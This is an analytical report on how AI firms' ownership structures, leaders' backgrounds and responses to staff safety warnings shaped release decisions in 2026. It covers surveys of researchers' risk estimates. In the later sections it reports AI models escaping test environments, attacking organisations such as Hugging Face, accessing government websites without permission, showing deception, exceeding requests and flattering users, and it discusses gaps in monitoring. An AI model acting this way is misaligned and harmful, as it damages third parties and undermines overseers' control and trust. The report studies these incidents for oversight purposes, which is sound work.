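Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The listing gave the founders firmer control of the company, although a listing normally gives outside investors more influence.

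According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The other shareholders can't outvote that company even if they all vote together. Before the listing, the co-founders each owned a roughly equal stake. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* pointed out that these modest stakes alone would have given them little say among public shareholders.

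The power to override the trust also seems to have moved. In June, Fortune reported that a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. At that point the directors will also start serving staggered three-year terms, so an investor couldn't replace them all in one election.

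All this gives Anthropic's founders unusual discretion over how they manage the company. They can delay a profitable model without fear that shareholders will vote them out. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models 11 days after the listing. The founders could also release a model that the trust's directors considered dangerous, at least until the trust replaced enough of the board to stop them. Investors can still sell their shares, and a falling price would make it harder to raise money and to keep staff whose pay is partly in stock.

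The public benefit form adds little to these checks, because it does much more to protect leaders who want to be careful than to restrain those who don't. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) cites experts who say the form leaves the company wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society. One of them, the law professor Stavros Gadinis, gives the example of Twitter, whose directors had a duty to accept Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022 even if they thought he was the wrong owner. A public benefit charter would have let them weigh other factors.

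### Where one founder decides

At Meta and SpaceX, a single founder has voting control. Nobody at Meta can outvote Zuckerberg, so a director who objected to a model release he wanted could argue or resign. Lichtenberg (2026) compares Anthropic's shares with those of Meta and SpaceX in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, but Anthropic's founders divide their control among seven people, which leaves some room for disagreement.

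Musk has similar freedom at xAI, whose safety framework barely limits him. The firm has published thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that crosses one. It also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. This is a good reason to check what a safety framework requires when a model fails a test, as well as which tests it lists.

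Google DeepMind is part of Google, so Hassabis reports to Sundar Pichai. Alphabet's founders hold just over half of its shareholder votes. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects before release, and its AGI Safety Council, which DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has led, deals with more extreme risks. Both councils consist of insiders. The Future of Life Institute considers it unclear which body, if any, could halt a release against executives' wishes, and recommends appointing an executive risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli's study of banks gives some support to this recommendation, provided the officer has real standing in the firm.

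Microsoft has no controlling founder. Nadella answers to a conventional board and to shareholders who can vote its members out, so he probably has the least freedom of the American leaders in the table. Whether that helps safety depends on what the shareholders want.

DeepSeek and Z.ai have published no safety framework. But Chinese firms must pass a government security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, so officials there can block a release in a way that American states can't. The assessment has dealt mostly with what chatbots say about politics and other sensitive subjects, and much less with whether a model could help someone break into a network.

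### Laws, auditors and the White House

American state laws limit what leaders can hide more than what they can release:

- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.
- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires a published framework, and gives firms 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers (November 2026), in *New York RAISE Act*.
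- **Illinois's SB 315** takes effect at the same time and adds yearly independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster (July 2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require them.

None of the three requires a firm to get permission before a release. They make it riskier for a firm to ignore its own framework, because outsiders can compare its actions with its promises. But the firms wrote those promises and can change them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development at certain danger points, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

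The fines are also small. New York can fine a firm up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $16.8 billion. Such a fine would hardly affect the decision of a leader weighing the cost of a delay against the loss from a defect, although a lawsuit or scandal that followed from the same report could cost far more.

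The federal government has had more direct influence, and in two cases it had the last word rather than the chief executive or the board. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners, at the government's request, and that Anthropic had to restrict access to two of its models because officials were worried about the models' hacking abilities.

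On 29 September 2026, AI firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. According to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, but not Microsoft, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the firms must choose their auditors before they know exactly what the auditors will check.

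Three bills in Congress would each go further, setting up a regulator in the Commerce Department and letting the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release. If it became law, whether a dangerous model came out would depend less on the chief executive's background and more on the regulator's expertise.

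### Do the safety grades follow the leaders' backgrounds?

The July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index is the easiest way to compare the firms. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, not including Microsoft, on 37 indicators. They used public documents and the companies' survey answers, with evidence up to 3 June. The highest possible score is 4.3.

| Company | Grade | Score | Leader | AI researcher? |
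|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Dario Amodei | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Sam Altman | No |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Demis Hassabis | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Mark Zuckerberg | No |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Zhang Peng | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | Eddie Wu | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Elon Musk | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | Liang Wenfeng | Borderline |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Arthur Mensch | Yes |

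Researchers lead the firms in first, third and last place. Mensch worked on language models at DeepMind before he co-founded Mistral. Whether researcher-led firms have a higher average depends on whether Liang counts as a researcher, which is debatable. If he does, the five firms led by researchers average 1.27 and the other four 1.28. If he doesn't, the averages are 1.47 for researcher-led firms and 1.12 for the others.

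A much neater pattern would still be weak evidence. Imagine seven firms, three of them led by researchers, and suppose those three took the top three places. There are

(7 × 6 × 5) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 35

possible sets of three places, so chance alone would put the researchers in the top three once in 35 tries, or about 3 percent of the time. That sounds impressive. But if one of the researchers' firms dropped out of the top three, the result would be unremarkable, because researchers would take at least two of the top three places in 13 of the 35 cases, or 37 percent.

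Even the 3 percent figure holds only if someone chose how to sort the leaders before looking at the grades. One could also sort them by doctorates, patents, engineering degrees or years spent programming. If someone tried ten unrelated ways of splitting the seven firms into groups of three and four, the chance that at least one group of three would consist of the three top-graded firms is about 25 percent.

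The Future of Life Institute's safety rankings also changed while the firms' leaders stayed the same. Between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Zuckerberg's and Musk's technical expertise is unlikely to have changed enough in those months to explain the shifts.

A high grade doesn't necessarily mean that a firm's models are safe, either. Ten of the 37 indicators concern how much information a firm shares, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. The Chinese firms, which lost marks for having no published framework, average 0.74, while the five firms based in America and Britain average 1.78. That gap is far larger than the one between firms led by researchers and the other firms, whether or not Liang is counted as a researcher.

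The firms' founding missions fit the grades better than anything in their leaders' biographies. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all began with a stated concern about the dangers of very capable AI, and they hold the top three places out of nine. If the ranking were random, the chance of that would be 1 in 84. But someone would notice this pattern, too, only after seeing the grades. The three firms are also among the richest, with more staff to write frameworks and answer surveys.

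## Does knowing how to build AI make people more worried about it?

AI firms' safety grades don't clearly depend on whether a researcher runs the firm. That would make sense if AI researchers themselves disagreed about the danger. If technical expertise helps people understand how AI could cause harm, experts should roughly agree on the size of the risk, much as structural engineers would on how much weight a bridge can bear.

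### What AI researchers said in 2023

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They got 2,778 replies, or 15 percent of those they reached. They kept the invitation vague so that worried researchers wouldn't be more likely to answer. Respondents saw one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random:

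| Outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Researchers disagreed widely. On the first question, half put the risk at 5 percent or less, while at least a quarter put it at 19 percent or more.

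The wording of the questions also affected the answers. The second median was twice the first, though it should have been no higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

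Researchers in industry and in universities gave the same median, 5 percent. Those who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues report a much wider gap on a related question. Among those who had thought a lot, 71 percent gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance, compared with 34 percent of the others. But the same appendix also reports a median of 5 percent for both groups on those outcomes. That is impossible if 71 percent of one group answered above 10 percent, so the smaller gap is safer to rely on.

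Another reason to treat these estimates carefully is that the same researchers misjudged how fast AI would improve, a subject they knew much more about. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Mills (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm* that about three years later, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove one of these, the Riemann hypothesis. The survey asked about AI working without further human help, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result still came far sooner than most of the researchers expected.

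Two newer surveys suggest that many experts are worried, although their questions differed. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's anonymous answers and revise their own. On average, the experts gave a 21.5 percent chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so this figure isn't comparable with estimates of extinction risk. The experts rated competition between developers as severe a risk as dangerous capabilities, which fits the view that incentives matter as much as knowledge.

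*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35 percent of Grace and colleagues' respondents preferred slower progress and 38 percent preferred faster. If opinion has really shifted that much, the most likely cause is what AI systems have done since, because these researchers already knew how to build them in 2023.

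### Who knows the basic ideas of AI safety?

Grace and colleagues didn't test what their respondents knew about safety. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about both capability and safety concepts. Most of the 1,090 people he invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers.

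Field asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety:

- **The alignment problem** is how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want.
- **Scalable oversight** means checking and controlling systems that are more capable than the people overseeing them.
- **Instrumental convergence** is the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.
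- **Coherent extrapolated volition** is a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

| Concept | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

Field writes in his abstract that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, but his data show that 21 percent knew it at least fairly well.

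People can know an idea without knowing the term for it. Just over half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop a drive to preserve itself, a central example of instrumental convergence, although most of them barely knew that term. Similarly, 43 percent barely knew the term "empirical risk minimisation", a basic concept in machine learning theory that they presumably used in their work all the time.

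People who knew more about safety were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. People who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Familiarity with the concept accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers.

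If anything, the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning itself. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's comparison that "a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert".

### Does knowledge cause worry, or worry cause knowledge?

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research. But the effect could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about ideas such as instrumental convergence than people who dismiss the subject. Grace and colleagues give the same warning about their respondents who had thought a lot about the question.

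Self-selection can strongly affect such results. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, attendees gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Grace and colleagues' respondents gave a mean estimate of 16.2 percent on almost the same question.

Even a few safety researchers can create a link between knowledge and worry in a survey like Field's. Suppose 10 of 100 experts work on safety, and all 10 know a certain concept and are worried. Of the other 90, 20 know the concept and 70 don't, and half of each group is worried. Overall, 20 of the 30 experts who know the concept are worried (67 percent), compared with 35 of the 70 who don't (50 percent), even though knowing the concept makes no difference outside the safety group. Field recruited most of his safety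 researchers through an AI safety fellowship, and people probably apply for one because they are already concerned.

Field also ran a small experiment that avoids this problem. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four passages: three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change could have been due to chance. This is some evidence against the idea that experts would worry if they heard the arguments, but it isn't strong. The passages took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people got past that point in the survey, or about 22 for each passage. Years of studying how models fail might have a much larger effect.

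### The same skills and opposite conclusions

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could endanger humanity, while LeCun thinks this is very unlikely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts LeCun's estimate of the risk at 0 percent and Hinton's at about 50 percent, based on a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. These numbers are rough, and people have given different ones at different times, but the gap between the two men is too large for any plausible correction to close.

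Hinton argues that a system with almost any goal has reason to gain power and avoid being switched off, because both would help it achieve that goal. He also points out that there are few examples of less intelligent beings controlling more intelligent ones. A system much cleverer than its overseers could persuade or deceive them.

LeCun replies that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate. He thinks humans want to dominate because they evolved as social animals, and that AI systems will have whatever objectives engineers give them. He expects engineers to build in limits and improve them gradually, as they did with aircraft. He has also argued that there is time to do this because language models can't lead to human-level intelligence. That argument looks weaker now that language models are helping to prove famous theorems, but his argument about goals doesn't depend on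 it.

The two men disagree about what goals future systems will have, and whether engineers will notice dangerous ones in time. Neither man's argument depends on a fact about training neural networks that the other doesn't know. Field found a similar division among his respondents. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others as an agent that might resist control.

People inside the frontier firms also disagree. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at OpenAI and Anthropic over unreleased models that staff have struggled to control. Some insiders think the problem can be solved, and others think the companies should stop training new models.

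Several prominent researchers said publicly in September 2026 that they were worried. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's foundation board that month, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports a similar estimate from a senior researcher at Anthropic.

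These numbers aren't unusual, since between 41 and 51 percent of Grace and colleagues' respondents gave at least 10 percent in 2023, depending on the question. People outside safety research worry too. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month with a warning that AI could kill everyone, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which models gain most of their general ability. But people who speak out are not a random sample, because researchers who think the risk is negligible have little reason to say so.

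### What the firms' leaders say

Dario Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. The second is that OpenAI's models had attacked organisations unrelated to their task. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of models that behave just as badly could take over the internet.

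Amodei proposes that each firm give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that firms in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments try to reach a global agreement. Anthropic has committed to the first of these whatever its rivals do.

Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then couldn't act independently in any coherent way and researchers could have learned little from them. He was already an expert in 2023, so expertise alone can't explain why he now wants to slow down, though it may have helped him judge what the new evidence meant.

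In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8.

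A limit on perplexity per token would be difficult to apply across firms because they divide text into tokens differently, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*. Suppose two models both give the correct word a one-in-sixteen chance. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity per token is 16. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a one-in-four chance, its perplexity per token is only 4, although it predicts the word no better. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to the limit than they are. Measuring perplexity per word would avoid this.

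Mills reports that Sam Altman, who has no research career, called Pachocki's proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work and has no technical degree, also puts control first. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). The code would require models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

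A leader's technical training poorly predicts what they will say about the risk. Leaders with very different backgrounds now publicly support limits on AI or firmer control of it, while LeCun and Hinton, whose backgrounds are very similar, disagree about whether the danger is serious.

Leaders' statements are also a poor guide to what they will do. A firm gives up much less by calling for common limits than by delaying its own model, and such limits would hold back its rivals too. Pachocki had already called for an industry slowdown in September. According to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, OpenAI reported the same day that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human. Pachocki may have been sincere, since someone can want the whole industry to slow down without wanting their own firm to do so alone.

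Leaders' real views are also hard to know. Coxon said that executives express more fear in private than to the press, whereas several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are. Both accounts could be true of different executives.

### Why the starting estimate matters

Two leaders who understand a warning equally well can still make different release decisions if they disagree about the danger. In the threshold model of warnings, both experts read the warning equally well, but the overconfident one, having started with a lower estimate of the danger, released the product anyway.

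Skill at building models doesn't seem to determine that starting estimate. Safety expertise might influence it more, because it includes knowing how often similar models have failed and whether the tests would have caught the fault. Field's results are consistent with this, but they can't separate the effect of knowing about safety from that of already being worried.

Pachocki's proposal shows why a leader would need both kinds of knowledge. He expects models to gain further transformative abilities soon, based on the recent trend in perplexity. But he doesn't know what those abilities will be, and he admits developers may not be testing for them yet.

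## How have AI firms' leaders responded to internal safety warnings?

Leaks, court documents and the firms' own statements have revealed about a dozen cases, most of them since 2023, in which leaders had to decide whether to wait, as their own staff had asked. Leaders' views on AI's dangers don't show how they respond to such requests.

Leaders' responses to internal safety warnings should differ under each of the three rival answers. If expertise mainly improves understanding, leaders who have been AI researchers should act on warnings sooner than other leaders. If it mainly increases confidence, they should overrule staff more often. If incentives and structure matter most, the same leader should decide differently when deadlines, competitors or rules change.

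Comparing the same leader at different times is most useful, because the leader's background stays the same. Bertrand and Schoar could make a similar comparison only for managers who changed firms. Most leaders of AI firms have stayed at the same firm, but the pressure on them has changed a great deal.

### When OpenAI kept to its schedule

Complaints that OpenAI puts speed before safety go back years. Jan Leike, who helped lead its research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (CBS News, *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*). Two months later, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of its model GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before knowing the results. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful but that it hadn't cut corners.

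In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Some expert testers said the new version's behaviour felt slightly off, but they couldn't quantify the problem. The automatic tests had gone well and users in a trial liked the update. OpenAI released it on 25 April. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

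The evidence for this episode is strong, because OpenAI described it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and admitted that it made the wrong decision, though it didn't say who made it. Like Thiokol's engineers, the testers had good reasons to worry but no exact figure to offer. OpenAI promised to let such impressions block future launches even when the numbers looked good, which moves some of the burden of proof from the testers to the people who want to release.

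The two employees who emailed top executives in 2026 complained more specifically that models were poorly monitored during tests. Executives replied that testing had to keep to schedule, and the employees told The New York Times that the company took no extra precautions. The models later attacked organisations including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Reporters saw the emails, and OpenAI has since confirmed part of the complaint. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) explains that the company's monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and hadn't covered every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it tests its more capable models with tools. The employees got roughly what they had asked for, but only after the attack. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20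 percent to the computing power the monitored models use, a substantial but manageable increase.

By rejecting the warning, the executives gave up a chance to catch the problem, but better monitoring might not have prevented the attack. In September OpenAI disclosed that one of its newest models had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review had found earlier cases that nobody had noticed.

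It isn't public which executives answered the emails. A longer Chinese-language account, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), adds that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, make many of the daily decisions about security. Employees said that Sam Altman wasn't deeply involved. Brockman is a programmer who helped build OpenAI's training systems, and Stuckey held the same security job at the software company Palantir. If either of them wrote the reply, it came from someone with far more relevant expertise than Altman, and Altman's background wouldn't explain the decision.

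Stuckey's response to a different warning gives a little support to the idea that experts can be too confident. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. OpenAI at first questioned their methods, and Stuckey wrote in a shared chat channel that it was sad they had gone to such lengths to make their point. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. As a security specialist, Stuckey presumably understood the finding, so ignorance doesn't explain his irritation. But this was only one bad-tempered message, and he later changed his mind.

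OpenAI staff had also been warning for years that spies or competitors could steal the company's technology. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, cites five people familiar with the matter. They said employees had raised the risk with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work.

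OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted places. In August 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources, an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security. In October, federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. If the five people are right, the directors can't give the usual explanation for a passive board, that managers withheld information from them.

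### When OpenAI held back

OpenAI's safety framework committed the company to pausing development of any model that reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. In August 2026 the company found preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. For two weeks OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold on 18 August.

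The rule seems to have worked as intended. OpenAI had decided years earlier how it would respond at that threshold, so nobody had to persuade others as a launch approached. It also acted on evidence that Astra *might* be dangerous, without waiting for proof. The testers of the GPT-4o update had no such rule to cite.

The attack on Hugging Face makes it harder to attribute OpenAI's response to the rule alone. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Yet in its own statement, the company listed the attack as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent, and described restrictions it had imposed immediately afterwards. Without the attack, OpenAI might have followed its framework less strictly, or decided that the evidence about Astra was too preliminary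 to count.

A month later, researchers at OpenAI raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI decided on 28 September not to release it. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on the market by early December, so the decision set OpenAI back only briefly against its competitors.

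OpenAI had reasons that week both to release its latest model and to delay it. It had a launch date and was preparing to sell shares to the public. But it had just paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had, among other things, accessed government websites without permission. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that OpenAI announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, timing that may have made the delay unusually good for its reputation.

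The decision is well documented because Jain explained it on the record, but much less is known about how OpenAI reached it. The researchers' messages haven't leaked, and it isn't clear whether Altman needed persuading or whether the safety committee that can halt a release was involved.

Within days OpenAI was in a dispute with some of its safety staff. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the dismissals involved people who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that the three published a letter answering the allegations. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

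The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. A firm must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, but a firm that wanted to silence critics could also accuse them of leaking. The dismissed employees' colleagues may not know which happened either. At Alcoa and OceanGate, employees could judge from a dismissal whether it was safe to speak up. Some of OpenAI's staff may now keep quiet even if the dismissals were justified.

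David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned at about the same time. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that this no longer works for such capable systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but thought the company took too little care as it hurried from launch to launch. He argued that AI firms don't know how to run a dangerous operation safely and should learn from people who run nuclear power plants. If he is right, OpenAI has plenty of capability expertise but too little of the kind Admiral Rickover had. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring.

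### Anthropic's promises and pauses

Dario Amodei is the best test of how research experience affects a chief executive, because he has worked on both AI capabilities and AI safety. His first big release decision was cautious. Anthropic trained an early version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after rivals had put chatbots on the market, and explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. No staff warning is on record, and the company is the main source for its own motives. But waiting probably put it at a considerable disadvantage, since ChatGPT became the best-known chatbot in the meantime.

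In February 2026 Anthropic removed the strictest promise from its safety framework, which was to pause training powerful models if they became too powerful for it to make safe. The new version no longer requires it to stop alone while competitors continue. Jared Kaplan, the co-founder responsible for judging the safeguards, told Time magazine that stopping Anthropic's training wouldn't help anyone if rivals were racing ahead.

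Kaplan makes a serious argument that if the most careful firm stops, less careful firms will set the pace and the world may be no safer. But every firm can say the same about its rivals. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki discussed a similar argument in September (quoted in Willison, 2026). He thought the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was that people will need them to defend against other AI, but he warned that this mustn't become an excuse for recklessness.

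It isn't known whether any of Anthropic's staff warned its leaders against the change. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers left both Anthropic and OpenAI that month, warning of risks. One of them, Mrinank Sharma, wrote in a public letter that he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions at Anthropic. He resigned two weeks before the new policy came out and didn't mention it, so his letter is weak evidence about that decision.

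In late July Anthropic reported two incidents. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, built a system to block models' attempts to escape their test environments, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

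On 14 August Anthropic said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, while Altman was explaining why OpenAI had slowed down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented this as a reversal of the firms' reputations. About two weeks later Anthropic announced its own pause, which, judging by its length, had probably begun before the Axios story appeared. In mid-August Altman, who had no research career, would have looked like the more cautious of the two leaders because Anthropic hadn't yet told the public what it was doing.

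Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, four months before the similar move at OpenAI that Reuters described. This fits the idea that a leader who understands the technology anticipates problems. But the difference could also come from the firms' security managers, and the earlier start didn't prevent Anthropic's own incidents.

In November an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had also delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. The company didn't say who had asked for the delay or how long it lasted, so this is the least well-supported example of leaders heeding a warning.

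In October 2026, METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, questioned how well Anthropic understood the risk from its own models. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, not because of safeguards or alignment training.

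METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that aren't in the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The limits on what models can do will weaken as the models improve, so a low risk in July is little evidence that the risk will stay low over the next year.

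The review suggests that having researchers in charge doesn't guarantee a sound risk assessment. To Anthropic's credit, it let critics see unpublished evidence and publish an unfavorable conclusion. Amodei paused releases about six weeks later, but no public evidence links the pause to METR's criticism.

### Are executives out of touch?

Much of the evidence about the mood inside these firms comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on conversations with about two dozen people. Employees of firms that Mills doesn't name complained that executives are out of touch with the risks. Researchers with direct knowledge of the unreleased models feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Staff have also debated whether to keep the most capable models inside the companies permanently.

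OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back even when this costs it money. The attack on Hugging Face supports the point about internal models, since the models that carried it out were unreleased. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson addressed whether executives are out of touch.

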